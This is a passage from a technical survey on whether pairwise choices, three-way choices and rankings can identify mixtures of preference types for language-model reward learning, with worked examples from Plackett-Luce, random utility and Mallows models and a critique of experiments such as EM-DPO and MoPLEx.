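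The same three responses also distinguish populations that are less evenly divided. If 60% of people have these rewards and 40% have the reverse, the pairwise data are the same as if 20% have them and 80% are indifferent. However, the middle response gets 12% of the choices in the divided population and 29% in the mostly indifferent one. It would also get 29% if the other 80% disagreed about political tone but the three responses had the same tone. Detecting that disagreement requires responses that differ in tone.

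The effect also shows in which responses lose votes when a new one is added. *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) gives an example, adapted here, of researchers choosing a conference for their papers. Sixty per cent work on computer vision and always prefer CVPR. The other 40% prefer the machine-learning conferences ICML and ICLR, with no favourite between them. CVPR beats each of the others 60% of the time, and ICML and ICLR tie. A single type with weights 3, 2 and 2 fits these pairs perfectly, but it predicts that CVPR will get only 43% of the papers when all three conferences are available. The real figure is still 60%, because adding either machine-learning conference takes papers only from the other.

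Chierichetti and colleagues also show that choices among three responses can distinguish the two mirror populations from the previous section. In the first population, half the people like both of the original responses and half dislike both, while in the second, everyone likes one and dislikes the other. Suppose liking a response multiplies its weight by 10 and disliking it divides the weight by 10. A third response that people neither like nor dislike then wins 44% of the time in the first population and 9% of the time in the second.

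### Responses with measurable attributes

These examples show that three responses can distinguish particular populations. The most general positive result comes from economics. In *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012) model a person's reward as $\beta\cdot\psi(x,y)$, a weighted sum of known attributes. They prove that best-of-$n$ choices determine the whole density $f(\beta)$ of weights in the population, with no limit on the number of types and no exceptional set of parameters. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for language models, with four conditions.

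People must choose from at least three responses, and the responses a person sees must not depend on that person's weights. Each response's attributes must also be able to take any values in some small region around zero, independently of the other responses' attributes. Only differences between attributes affect a choice, so "around zero" means that some sets must contain responses that differ only slightly, in every possible direction.

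The remaining condition limits how common extreme preferences are. Let $m_l$ be the average of $\lVert\beta\rVert^l$ over the population. All these averages must be finite and must satisfy the *Carleman condition*,

$$\sum_{l\ge1} m_l^{-1/l}=\infty ,$$

which keeps them from growing too fast. A finite number of types always passes. If nobody's $\beta$ is longer than $B$, every term of the sum is at least $1/B$. Normal and exponential distributions pass too. A log-normal distribution fails, since its terms shrink like $e^{-l/2}$, and the theorem says nothing about such a population.

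The argument works through moments, meaning the average of $\beta$, the average of its square, and so on. Take three responses, two with attributes at zero and one with attributes $s\,d$, where $d$ is a direction and $s$ a small number. A person chooses the third with probability $g(s\,\beta\cdot d)$, where

$$g(t)=\frac{e^{t}}{e^{t}+2}=\frac13+\frac29\,t+\frac1{27}\,t^2-\frac1{81}\,t^3+\dots$$

Averaged over the population, the share choosing that response is

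$$\frac13+\frac29\,E[\beta\cdot d]\,s+\frac1{27}\,E[(\beta\cdot d)^2]\,s^2-\frac1{81}\,E[(\beta\cdot d)^3]\,s^3+\dots$$

An observer who knows this share exactly for small $s$ can find each average by differentiating the share repeatedly at $s = 0$. Doing this for all directions $d$ gives every moment of $\beta$, and the Carleman condition ensures that only one distribution has those moments.

For a pair, the corresponding curve is $\sigma(t)=\tfrac12+\tfrac14t-\tfrac1{48}t^3+\dots$, which has no even powers of $t$ above the constant term, so the average of $(\beta\cdot d)^2$ never appears in the data. With $n$ responses, the $l$-th derivative at zero is a non-zero multiple of an *Eulerian polynomial* evaluated at $-(n-1)$. The coefficients of this polynomial are positive whole numbers, and the first and last are 1, so its only possible rational root is $-1$. A derivative can therefore vanish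 only if $n=2$, and choices among any fixed number of responses from three upwards are enough to recover every moment.

The theorem requires only small differences between responses, but small differences make estimation difficult. If half the people have $\beta\cdot d=0.5$ and half have −0.5, 34.2% choose the third response, compared with 33.3% if everyone were indifferent. It takes about 11,000 answers for this gap to reach twice its standard error. With values of 2 and −2, the share is 42.5%, and about 120 answers are enough. Both calculations concern only the average square of $\beta\cdot d$. Distinguishing two divided populations with the same mean and spread requires higher moments, which are much harder to measure.

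### Whether text meets the conditions

Independence is the easiest condition to satisfy, because a developer can assign prompts and responses to paid annotators at random. Choices collected from a chatbot's users probably violate it, because users write their own prompts. For example, programmers mostly judge code, so if they also prefer terse responses, the developer can't tell from the data whether they chose terse responses because of that preference or because of the topic.

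The condition on attributes is harder to meet. Some attributes are discrete, such as whether a response contains an apology or how many caveats it has. Length is close to continuous, but it tends to vary with other attributes. If longer responses were always more informative in the same proportion, no choice data could separate a preference for length from a preference for information. A developer can reduce this problem by deliberately writing some long responses that contain little information and some short ones that contain a lot.

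When the number of types is finite, the responses need not be nearly identical, but the developer still needs their attributes to vary in every direction. The choice frequencies are then analytic functions of the attributes, so their values in any small open region determine them everywhere, including near zero.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem takes the attributes as given. A reward model learns its own features from the same choices used to identify the types, and the proof does not cover this case. Chidambaram and colleagues motivate the linear model with attributes a person could name, such as relevance and style, and list nonlinear rewards as an open question.

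### Three simulated personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the benefit of a third response in a simulation designed to make pairwise comparisons fail. They used MPI, a dataset of 990 short phrases about personality, each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five traits. They invented three personalities, each with a weight for every trait. Each personality's reward for a phrase is the phrase's score multiplied by the personality's weight for that trait.

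| Personality | Share | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 30% | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2.5 |
| P2 | 30% | −3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| P3 | 40% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

P1 and P2 have opposite preferences and equal shares, so their pairwise choices cancel out. Each simulated user made only one choice, from either two or three phrases, according to the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to three options. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open language model, with EM-DPO, which extends DPO by using expectation-maximization to train a separate copy of the model for each inferred type.

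The table shows how often the trained models correctly predicted each personality's preferences. "Known types" means the researchers trained on the true labels, with plenty of data. The last column is the average of the three accuracies, weighted by each personality's share.

| Training | P1 | P2 | P3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
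| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
| One model for everybody | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |

As expected from the theory, adding a third option raises accuracy for P1 and P2, which is close to chance with two options, by 6.9 and 3.4 percentage points. Accuracy for P3, which has no mirror image, falls by 1.7 points. The average gain is 2.4 points, about a seventh of the gap between two-option training and training with known types, although some of that gap is due to the known-type models being trained on more data.

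The gain is also uncertain. The published settings list 256 evaluation examples, which would give each accuracy a standard error of about 3 points, and the results have no error bars. Chidambaram and colleagues describe EM-DPO with three options as the best method on both of their measures, but for P3 the single model for everybody was more accurate. A simpler method, which groups users by the text they chose and trains one model per group without inferring types from a choice model, also gained 0.7 to 1.6 points from the third option. Part of the benefit may therefore be that a choice among three contains more information than a choice between two.

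The simulation also does not meet the conditions of the theorem that motivates it. Each phrase has a score on only one trait, so the phrases have at most eleven different combinations of attributes, far from the open region the theorem requires. Three options may well identify these personalities anyway, but Fox and colleagues' proof does not guarantee it. The experiment is best read as a small demonstration that three-way choices can reduce the mirror problem in practice. It does not show how much a developer would gain with real people, whose types are less tidy and seldom exact opposites.

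### Are three options necessary?

The title of the paper refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences", which is too strong. One of its own lemmas describes an alternative. If the developer knows the probability $p$ with which a particular person chooses the first response in a pair, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\cdot\big(\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2)\big)$$

is a linear equation for that person's weights. Pairs that vary in every attribute direction give enough equations to solve for $\beta$. Pairwise comparisons can therefore reveal a person's preferences if the same person answers many of them.

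Chidambaram and colleagues reply that the number of pairs must grow with the number of attributes, which is very large in a realistic reward model. The practical burden is even greater, because the lemma uses choice probabilities, and each answer to a pair is only a single draw from one. But the lemma also recovers each person's weights separately, which is more than a mixture requires, since a mixture has a few sets of weights that thousands of people share.

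Their second experiment used this kind of data, with 32 pairwise answers from each of 1,500 users simulated from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. EM-DPO came within 2.5 percentage points of the accuracy of models trained with the countries known. However, one model for everybody did about as well, so finding the types could make little difference in this test, and the result is weaker support for linked pairs than it seems.

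A stricter model of the population can also make the third option unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues proved this for almost all parameter values when the population consists of two Bradley-Terry types. The word "necessity" is justified when developers collect one answer per person and want to recover an arbitrary distribution of preferences.

### A fixed list of responses

Zhao and Xia prove a theorem that seems to contradict Fox and colleagues. Choices from sets of up to $s$ responses cannot strictly identify a mixture of $k$ Plackett-Luce types when

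$$k\ge\frac{s+1}{2}.$$

Even a mixture of two types cannot be identified from choices among three responses. The theorem rules out identifying a mixture of $k$ types unless people see sets of at least $2k$ responses, which means four responses for two types, six for three and eight for four.

The difference is that Zhao and Xia consider a fixed list of responses without attributes. Each type can give each response any weight, and what a type thinks of one response implies nothing about the others. Their proof again uses types that single out one special response. Let the special response have weight $u$ in one type and $v$ in the other, with all remaining weights equal to 1. If $\alpha$ is the share of the first type, the special response wins in a set of $j$ responses with probability

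$$\alpha\,\frac{u}{u+j-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{v}{v+j-1}.$$

Only sets that contain the special response are informative, so pairs and sets of three give two equations for the three unknowns $\alpha$, $u$ and $v$. Sets of four give the third equation. In general, with $k$ types and sets of up to $s$ responses, there are $2k-1$ unknowns and $s-1$ useful set sizes, so $s$ must be at least $2k$.

Chierichetti and colleagues have a numerical example in which the shares are already known to be two thirds and one third.

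| | Population X | Population Y |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the special response, larger type | 4/9 | 4 |
| Weight of the special response, smaller type | 64 | 0 |
| It wins in a pair | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| It wins in a set of three | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| It wins in a set of four | 40.4% | 38.1% |

A weight of zero is not strictly allowed, but according to the paper, a small change to the example makes all weights positive. In population X, most people mildly dislike the special response and a minority nearly always chooses it. In population Y, most people like it and a minority never chooses it. A developer who wants to please the majority should avoid the response in X and use it in Y, but choices from pairs and sets of three can't show which population is the real one. With sets of four, it takes about 1,700 answers for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

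Attributes resolve the conflict between the theorems because they let a developer ask about related responses. Suppose the special response differs from the others only in being more playful, and the developer writes a version that is half as playful. In a linear reward model, the new response has half the reward, so its weight is the square root of the original weight. The weights in population X become 2/3 and 8, and those in population Y become 2 and 0. In a set of three, people choose the new response 43% of the time in X and 33% in Y. Each degree of playfulness provides another equation for the same unknown preferences, so the developer no longer needs a larger set.

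The extra information comes from assuming that someone who likes a playful response likes a half-playful one half as much. If some people enjoy a little humour but hate a lot of it, the square-root rule is wrong and the inferred types may be wrong too. A fixed list avoids this assumption but requires larger sets.

### What sets of two, three and four can identify

Zhao and Xia also prove a positive result. Choices from sets of two, three and four strictly identify two types over any list of at least four responses, even when the shares are unknown. The proof extracts rankings from choices. Everyone who picks C as the best of A, B and C would either pick C from all four responses or rank D first and C second. Hence

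$$P(\text{D first, C second})=P(\text{C best of A, B, C})-P(\text{C best of all four}).$$

In the four-response population from the first section, this gives $0.443-0.300=0.143$ without anyone having to rank the responses. The frequencies of the top two places, together with the pairwise comparisons, are enough to identify both types.

Sets of four responses guard against exceptional populations. Smaller sets work for most pairs of types, or for every pair if the developer knows more in advance.

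| Choices from | Assumptions about the two types | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of two and three | Equal shares, at least three responses | Strictly identifiable (Chierichetti and colleagues) |
| Sets of two and three | Known but unequal shares, three responses | Generically but not strictly identifiable (Tang) |
| Sets of three only | At least four responses | Generically identifiable (Zhang and colleagues) |
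| Sets of two, three and four | Unknown shares, at least four responses | Strictly identifiable (Zhao and Xia) |

With two types in equal shares and three responses, there are four unknown weights and five independent frequencies. Choices from the full set determine the average of the two types' weights for each response, but not how far apart the types are. Chierichetti and colleagues needed a long case-by-case argument to show that only one set of weights fits the frequencies. If the shares are unequal and unknown, there are five unknowns for the five frequencies, but more than one mixture can fit them.

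Tang shows that with three responses and a known share, identification fails only for a set of true weights with measure zero. The equations reduce to a degree-four equation in one of the weights, which has at most four solutions, including the true weight. Any other mixture that fits must solve two cubic equations at once, which is possible only if the true weights satisfy a particular polynomial equation. Tang extends the result to longer lists and conjectures that choices from all possible sets identify every two-type mixture over four or more responses. Zhao and Xia's slightly older theorem appears to cover this case.

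The proofs differ in how practical it would be to collect the data they require. For a list of $n$ responses, Tang's method uses choices from sets of $n$ and $n-1$ responses, and the number of answers it needs grows with $n^3$. People may be able to choose from that many products on a shelf, but they can't realistically read a hundred long AI responses and pick the best. Tang left open whether an efficient method exists for small sets and arbitrary shares.

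When the types have equal shares, Chierichetti and colleagues found an efficient method that uses sets of two and three responses. The developer first finds two *anchor* responses whose relative weights differ between the types, then shows every other response together with these anchors. For $n$ responses, this takes about $6n$ choice frequencies, or 600 for a hundred responses. If the developer must fix all the sets before knowing which responses make good anchors, their method takes about $2n^2$ frequencies, or almost 20,000 for a hundred responses. Each frequency requires answers from many people.

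The anchors are needed to match types across sets, a problem that also arises in much simpler studies. Suppose two populations each consist of two equally common types. Each type gives weight 2 to I or J if it especially likes that response, and every other weight is 1. In one population, one type likes both I and J and the other likes neither. In the other population, one type likes only I and the other likes only J. If I and J never appear in the same set, the two populations give identical data, however large the sets are. For the same reason, a developer who divides a long list into groups of four that share only one response cannot always match the types across groups when the types are equally common.

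### Without the Plackett-Luce model

All the positive results so far rely on a specific formula for how people choose. If people instead have fixed rankings, best-of-$s$ choices cannot distinguish the two test populations. Four responses form eleven sets with at least two members, and the choices from every set are the same in both populations.

| Responses shown | Choices in population 1 | Choices in population 2 |
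|---|---|---|
| A and B, with or without others | Half A, half B | Half A, half B |
| A without B | All A | All A |
| B without A | All B | All B |
| Only C and D | Half C, half D | Half C, half D |

*Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) uses this pair of populations to show that comparisons of two or three responses can fail to identify the mixture. Asking people to choose the single best of all four responses also fails, because they reveal their preferred refusal only when no answer is available, and then they reveal nothing about their preferred answer.

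Best-of-$s$ choices have this limitation in general. From the choice frequencies for every possible set, the developer can work out how many people rank a given group of responses at the top, in any order, with a given response next. In the test populations, everybody ranks A and B at the top, half as A-B and half as B-A. Half then rank C next, and half rank D. The developer cannot tell from the choices which people continue with which refusal, so swapping the ends of the two rankings turns population 1 into population 2 without changing the choice frequencies. Whenever two distributions of fixed rankings produce the same choices, a series of such swaps turns one into the other.

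This is why random utility models are not unique, a result Lin traces to Fishburn (1998). The problem grows quickly with the number of responses. For $m$ responses, all possible sets together provide $1+2^{m-1}(m-2)$ independent frequencies. If the $m!$ rankings have more unknown shares than that, the shares cannot all be identified, and a developer who wants identifiability must rule out some rankings in advance.

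| Responses | Possible rankings | Most rankings that an identifiable model can allow |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 6 | 720 | 130 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 770 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 4,098 |

Turansick (2025), in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, proves tight bounds of this kind and concludes that the permissible fraction of rankings rapidly approaches zero as the number of alternatives grows. These are upper limits, so a model with far fewer rankings can still fail to be identified, as the test populations do with only four rankings between them.

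Choices can identify the mixture in some models that allow only a few rankings. Turansick shows that this is true of the "Latin square", which for four responses is the rankings A-B-C-D, B-C-D-A, C-D-A-B and D-A-B-C. No two of these have the same top two or the same top three responses, so no two can exchange endings. A developer could also identify the test populations by assuming that everyone who likes short answers likes short refusals, but that would assume the answer to the question.

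Limiting the population to a few Plackett-Luce types is another such restriction. Chierichetti and colleagues cite a result by McFadden and Train (2000) that mixtures of these types can approximate any random utility model arbitrarily closely. Two types with extreme weights are enough to approximate the test populations, and choices from pairs then differ only slightly between the populations, as shown in the previous section. Choices from larger sets might make the difference clearer.

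Give the responses in each type's ranking the weights $1,\varepsilon,\varepsilon^2,\varepsilon^3$ from best to worst. For positive $\varepsilon$, Zhao and Xia's theorem applies, and choices from sets of two, three and four must distinguish the populations. In population 1, both types rank A two weight steps above C, so the share choosing A over C is $1/(1+\varepsilon^2)$. In population 2, one type ranks A three steps above C and the other only one step, which gives

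$$\frac12\left(\frac1{1+\varepsilon^3}+\frac1{1+\varepsilon}\right).$$

| Choice | $\varepsilon=0.1$, population 1 | $\varepsilon=0.1$, population 2 | $\varepsilon=0.01$, population 1 | $\varepsilon=0.01$, population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 0.990 | 0.954 | 0.9999 | 0.9950 |
| C best of A, C and D | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.0001 | 0.0050 |
| A best of all four | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

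The gap between the populations is roughly $\varepsilon/2$ and disappears as people become more consistent. Larger sets do not help here. Adding D to the comparison of A and C leaves the gap about the same size. When people choose from all four responses, the two populations choose each response equally often, because each response occupies the same two ranks in both populations.

If the formula were exactly right, a few hundred answers would be enough to detect even the smaller gap. But all the evidence comes from the rare occasions when someone prefers a refusal to an answer. Plackett-Luce noise makes such mistakes most likely between responses next to each other in a person's ranking, and real mistakes may follow another pattern. If people in population 1 tended to mix up responses of similar length, C would sometimes beat A and D would sometimes beat B. Plackett-Luce noise produces the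 same pattern in population 2, so the developer would conclude that people who like short answers want long refusals, when they actually want short ones.

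## Ranking several responses

In a ranking, a person orders all the responses shown from best to worst. This takes more effort than choosing the best one, but it records how the same person orders both the answers and the refusals, which best-of choices leave out. Everyone who puts A above B also puts C above D in population 1, but D above C in population 2. The four rankings are all different, so one person's full ranking is enough to tell which population that person comes from.

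Less complete rankings often lose this connection.

| What each person gives | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking of four | Half A-B-C-D, half B-A-D-C | Half A-B-D-C, half B-A-C-D |
| Ranking of A, B and C | Half A-B-C, half B-A-C | Half A-B-C, half B-A-C |
| Ranking of A, C and D | Half A-C-D, half A-D-C | Half A-C-D, half A-D-C |
| Top two of four, in order | Half A-B, half B-A | Half A-B, half B-A |
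| Best and worst of four | Half A and D, half B and C | Half A and C, half B and D |

The other two sets of three also give identical results. Any three responses leave out either an answer or a refusal, so nobody's ranking shows both preferences about length. The top two are always the answers, so ranking only those leaves the refusals unranked. Naming the best and the worst takes only two clicks, and it works because the best response shows which answer a person prefers and the worst shows which refusal they like less.

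Rankings of three responses add no information to best-of choices among the same three, because the subtraction in the previous section turns choice frequencies into ranking frequencies. Rankings start to add information at four responses, where they give 23 independent frequencies, compared with 17 from all the best-of choices together. If each person has a fixed ranking, the frequency of each full ranking is the share of people who hold it, so full rankings identify every such population without further modeling assumptions.

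Best-worst answers do not always identify the mixture. Suppose half the people rank four responses A-B-C-D and the other half rank them D-C-B-A. If everyone swaps B and C, the mixture changes, but the best-worst answers and all the pairwise percentages stay the same.

### How many types rankings can identify

When people are noisy, one type produces many different rankings, and an analyst has to work out which mixture of types lies behind the frequencies. Zhao and colleagues prove three results about $k$ Plackett-Luce types that rank $m$ responses. The types are not strictly identifiable if $m\le 2k-1$. Two types are strictly identifiable whenever $m\ge4$. For $m\ge6$, mixtures of up to

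$$\left\lfloor\frac{m-2}{2}\right\rfloor!$$

types are generically identifiable, where the half-brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial.

| Responses ranked | Strict identifiability fails for | Strict identifiability proved for | Generic identifiability proved for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 or more types | 2 types | 2 types |
| 5 | 3 or more | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 or more | 2 | 2 |
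| 7 | 4 or more | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 or more | 2 | up to 6 |
| 9 | 5 or more | 2 | up to 6 |
| 10 | 6 or more | 2 | up to 24 |

With eight responses and six types, almost every mixture can be identified, but some have a rival that fits equally well. With five responses and four types, as in the Irish election study, identifiability is not guaranteed for every mixture, or even for almost every mixture. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that $2k$ responses are always enough to identify every mixture of $k$ types (strict identifiability), but they prove this only for two types. Zhao and Xia still listed the case of three or more types as open in 2019.

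### One response that stands out

The proof of the negative result again uses types that are indifferent among all the responses except one, A. Response A has weight $e$, and the others share the remaining $1-e$ equally. Only A's position in such a person's ranking is informative.

The $m$ positions give $m-1$ independent frequencies, which are too few to determine the mixture's $2k-1$ unknowns if $m\le2k-1$. To prove that the mixture can't be identified in this case, Zhao and colleagues give a formula for two different mixtures of $k$ types that produce exactly the same frequencies.

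For two types and three responses, choose any four values $e_1<e_2<e_3<e_4$ and calculate

$$\beta_r=\frac{1+e_r}{\prod_{q\ne r}(e_r-e_q)}.$$

Two of these numbers are positive and two are negative. The positive ones, scaled to sum to one, are the shares in one population, and the absolute values of the negative ones, scaled the same way, are the shares in the other. The following example uses the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

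| | Population X | Population Y |
|---|---|---|
| Types | 72% have $e=0.2$, 28% have $e=0.4$ | 22% have $e=0.1$, 78% have $e=0.3$ |
| A first | $0.72\times0.2+0.28\times0.4=0.256$ | $0.22\times0.1+0.78\times0.3=0.256$ |
| A second | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| A last | 0.456 | 0.456 |

Within a type, A comes second with probability $2e(1-e)/(1+e)$ and last with probability $(1-e)^2/(1+e)$. B and C are interchangeable, so each row of the table splits equally between two rankings. For example, B-C-A and C-B-A each have probability 0.228 in both populations. Each of the six rankings has exactly the same probability in X as in Y, so no number of collected rankings would distinguish the two populations.

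In population X, 28% of people like A best, giving it a weight of 0.4 against 0.3 for each alternative. In population Y, nobody likes A best, because even the larger type gives it only 0.3 against 0.35 for each alternative. A developer who could give each type its favourite response should therefore keep A for the 28% in X and drop it in Y.

A fourth response solves the problem in theory. Suppose everyone likes D exactly as much as B and C. People then put A second 20.1% of the time in population X and 20.2% of the time in population Y. The exact gap is 0.15 percentage points, the largest for any position, and reaches twice its standard error only after about 280,000 rankings. The theorem for four responses guarantees that a difference exists, but not that it can be detected with a practical number of rankings.

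### Why longer rankings work

If two mixtures of two types produced the same rankings, subtracting one from the other would leave a weighted sum of four types' ranking probabilities equal to zero. Zhao and colleagues show that this cannot happen with four different types and at least four responses. In the main case of the proof, the other weights in each type depend linearly on A's weight, with B's weight equal to $pe+q$. The frequencies of "A first", "B first and A second" and "A first and B second" would then require

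$$t_1+t_2e+\frac{t_3}{1-pe-q}+\frac{t_4}{1-e}=0$$

for some constants $t_1,\dots,t_4$ that are not all zero. Multiplying out the fractions gives a polynomial of degree three at most, which has no more than three solutions, but each of the four types would have to be one. Some special cases need other frequencies, and the proof handles them separately.

The proof also leads to a way of estimating the types. For four responses, Zhao and colleagues choose the mixture whose predictions come closest to 20 observed frequencies: how often each response comes first, how often each ordered pair takes the top two places, and how often four particular full rankings occur. They prove that the estimates approach the truth as the data grow, if no weight is too close to zero. In their simulations, the method was much faster than an EM algorithm and about as accurate.

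The generic result has a different proof, which treats one ranking as several answers from the same person. With eight responses, Zhao and colleagues divide the list into two groups of three and one pair, and look only at the order within each group. Under the Plackett-Luce model, these orders are independent once the person's type is known, so any correlation between them in the population must come from the types.

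A general theorem by Allman and colleagues (2009) then applies. If the groups have $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ possible orders, $k$ types are generically identifiable when

$$\min(k,n_1)+\min(k,n_2)+\min(k,n_3)\ge2k+2.$$

Each of the two groups of three has six possible orders, and the pair has two. The left side is therefore $6+6+2=14$ for both six and seven types, which is just enough for six but less than the 16 needed for seven. The factorial in the theorem counts the possible orders of each larger group. It comes from this way of dividing the list, so rankings may be able to identify more types than the theorem gives.

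### Partial rankings

People rarely want to rank a long list, so Zhao and Xia ask which parts of a ranking are enough. They combine rankings of each person's top $l_1$ responses with rankings of smaller sets of up to $l_2$ responses, setting $l_2=1$ if there are no smaller sets. No such combination strictly identifies $k$ Plackett-Luce types when

$$l_1+l_2\le2k-1.$$

If people only rank small sets, identifying $k$ types requires showing them at least $2k$ responses at a time, however many responses there are in total. The same limit applies to best-of choices. Rankings of only the top two responses never strictly identify two types.

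In the construction with one unusual response, two different populations can produce every top-two ranking of four responses with the same probability. One population has 11/15 of its people at $e=0.2$ and 4/15 at $e=0.4$. The other has 7/30 at $e=0.1$ and 23/30 at $e=0.3$. In both, A comes first 25.3% of the time and second 24% of the time.

Zhao and Xia prove that top-three rankings are enough to identify a mixture of two types when there are at least four responses. Top-two rankings combined with pairwise comparisons are also enough. The table compares these results with what each format reveals about the test populations.

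| Format | Strictly identifies two Plackett-Luce types | Separates the test populations |
|---|---|---|
| Top two | No | No |
| Rankings of every set of three | No | No |
| Top two, plus pairs | Yes | No |
| Top three | Yes | Yes |
| Rankings of every set of four | Yes | Yes |
| Best and worst of four | No | Yes |

Zhao and Xia's results do not include the last row, but their construction covers it. With one unusual response, best-worst answers give two independent frequencies (how often A is best and how often it is worst), but there are three unknowns. A population with about 69% at $e=0.2$ and 31% at $e=0.4$ gives the same best-worst answers as one with 19% at $e=0.1$ and 81% at $e=0.3$. This result assumes that the response people name as worst is the one that would come last in a Plackett-Luce ranking. If they pick the worst response by a separate process, the model and its exceptions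 change.

Top-two rankings combined with pairwise comparisons can identify two types, but they fail on the test populations. The theorem requires every weight to be positive, and fixed rankings are only a limit of such types. Suppose each response in a type's ranking has ten times the weight of the next. The ranking A-B-C-D then makes up 37% of full rankings in population 1 and 8% in population 2, while no top-two or pairwise frequency differs between the populations by more than about four percentage points. If each weight is 100 times the next, A-B-C-D makes up 49% and 1% of full rankings, and the largest difference in top-two or pairwise frequencies falls to half a point. As people become more consistent, full rankings become more useful and top-two rankings with pairwise comparisons become less useful.

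The test populations also reveal a gap in a more general theorem by Zhao and Xia, which extends these combinations to any number of types. In the proof, Zhao and Xia claim to reconstruct the frequency of each top-three ranking of four responses from top-two rankings and pairs. The test populations agree on every top-two ranking and pair but differ in their top-three rankings, so this reconstruction is impossible in general. The data determine only the combined frequency of A-B-C and B-A-C. The result for two types has its own proof and is unaffected, but the claim for three or more types still needs an argument that uses the Plackett-Luce formula.

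Zhao and Xia also simulated how quickly the estimates improve with more data, using two types and ten responses. Estimates from top-three rankings improved faster than those from top-two rankings with pairs, or from choices among two, three and four responses. But they cite an earlier finding that people take much longer to pick their favourites from a long list than to rank a short one completely. So for a fixed amount of annotators' time, the format that gives the most information per answer may not be the best.

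### Other models of noise

The limit of $2k-1$ responses also applies to some models other than Plackett-Luce. In *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models*, Zhao, Villamil and Xia (2018) study models in which each response's utility has an independent random part with a symmetric distribution, such as the normal distribution in Thurstone's model. They prove that $k$ types in these models are not strictly identifiable from rankings of $2k-1$ or fewer responses.

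The counterexample uses symmetry. If one type likes A by some amount, another dislikes it by the same amount, and both are indifferent among the other responses, the second type ranks A last exactly as often as the first ranks it first. With three responses, one population can have a small group that likes A a lot and a large group that mildly dislikes it, while the other has a small group that dislikes A a lot and a large group that mildly likes it. With suitable shares, A comes first, second and last as often in one population as in the other.

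The theorem on generic identifiability requires at least six responses and at least $4k-2$ for $k$ types, so its condition for three types is ten responses. It covers any random utility model whose noise can take every value, even if the noise is asymmetric. On real rankings from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data, mixtures with normal noise fitted better than Plackett-Luce mixtures by the usual criteria. An analyst who relies on the Plackett-Luce theorems should therefore check whether other noise models give the same types.

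In a *Mallows model*, each type has a central ranking instead of weights. A person of that type gives ranking $\sigma$ with probability proportional to $\phi^{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pairs that $\sigma$ orders differently from the central ranking, and $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. People are more consistent when $\phi$ is smaller. According to Zhang and colleagues, Awasthi and colleagues proved that rankings identify mixtures of two Mallows types. *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (Liu and Moitra, 2018) extended the result to any fixed number of types. A Mallows type with $\phi$ below 1 cannot be indifferent among several responses, so the Plackett-Luce counterexample has no direct equivalent.

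The data requirements can also be modest. *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (2020) gives an algorithm that recovers all the central rankings exactly, with high probability. The number of observations it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of responses. That number also depends on how noisy people are, and more steeply when there are more types. These results rely on a rigid model, in which people of one type cannot have a strong preference between one pair of responses and a weak preference between another pair that is equally far apart in the type's central ranking.

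### Cutting rankings into pairs

A method that accepts only pairwise comparisons can still use rankings if the developer first splits each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs. Each pair is accurate, because under Plackett-Luce the chance that A ranks above B among four responses is the same as in a direct comparison. But if the developer pools the pairs, they can no longer tell which ones came from the same person.

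For four responses, pooling reduces 23 independent ranking frequencies to six pair frequencies, which are identical in the two test populations. This discards the information in the rankings that distinguishes the populations. Labeling each pair with an identifier for its ranking avoids this loss, because the six pairs determine the full ranking.

The proof for general random utility models shows how much it helps to know which comparisons came from the same person. It divides ten responses into five separate pairs, in two different ways, and uses only each person's order within the pairs. Those linked comparisons are enough to identify three types generically. Nobody appears to have proved the same result for any number of unlinked pairs.

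Cutting rankings into pairs also makes the dataset look larger than it is. A thousand rankings of four responses become 6,000 comparisons, but still come from a thousand people. As Zhao and Xia point out, comparisons from one ranking are not independent, because someone who puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. An analysis that treats them as 6,000 independent answers will understate the uncertainty.

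### MoPLEx

Most public datasets contain short rankings, and collecting longer ones is expensive. In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose lengthening existing rankings with responses that nobody has judged. They use the two test populations to show why short rankings can fail. They then fit Plackett-Luce types to language-model data with EM, giving each type its own adapter weights.

They first tested the effect of ranking length on artificial data. Each response was a list of $k$ integers, and type $c$ ranked responses by the $c$-th integer. They trained Qwen-3-0.6B, a small open language model, on up to 100,000 rankings and measured how often it assigned a ranking to the correct type. When each ranking contained only two responses, accuracy on mixtures of three and four types stayed close to random guessing, however much data they used. Longer rankings gave much higher accuracy.

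This result mixes two questions, whether the data identify the types and whether one answer reveals a person's type. Suppose the types are equally common and the integers are independent, with no ties. Someone who knew all four types could still match only 47% of pairwise answers to the right type, because most answers fit several types. With rankings of four responses, that person could match 94%. Accuracy would therefore rise with ranking length even if the types were already known.

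Pairs may still contain enough information to identify the types, despite the failure with them. When one response in a pair is ahead on the first integer and behind on all the others, the share of people who choose it equals the share of type 1. Because no type's weights are the opposite of another's, pooled pairs would identify the types if rewards were linear and the integers varied widely enough. But a language model is far more flexible than a linear reward, and EM can also settle on a poor solution.

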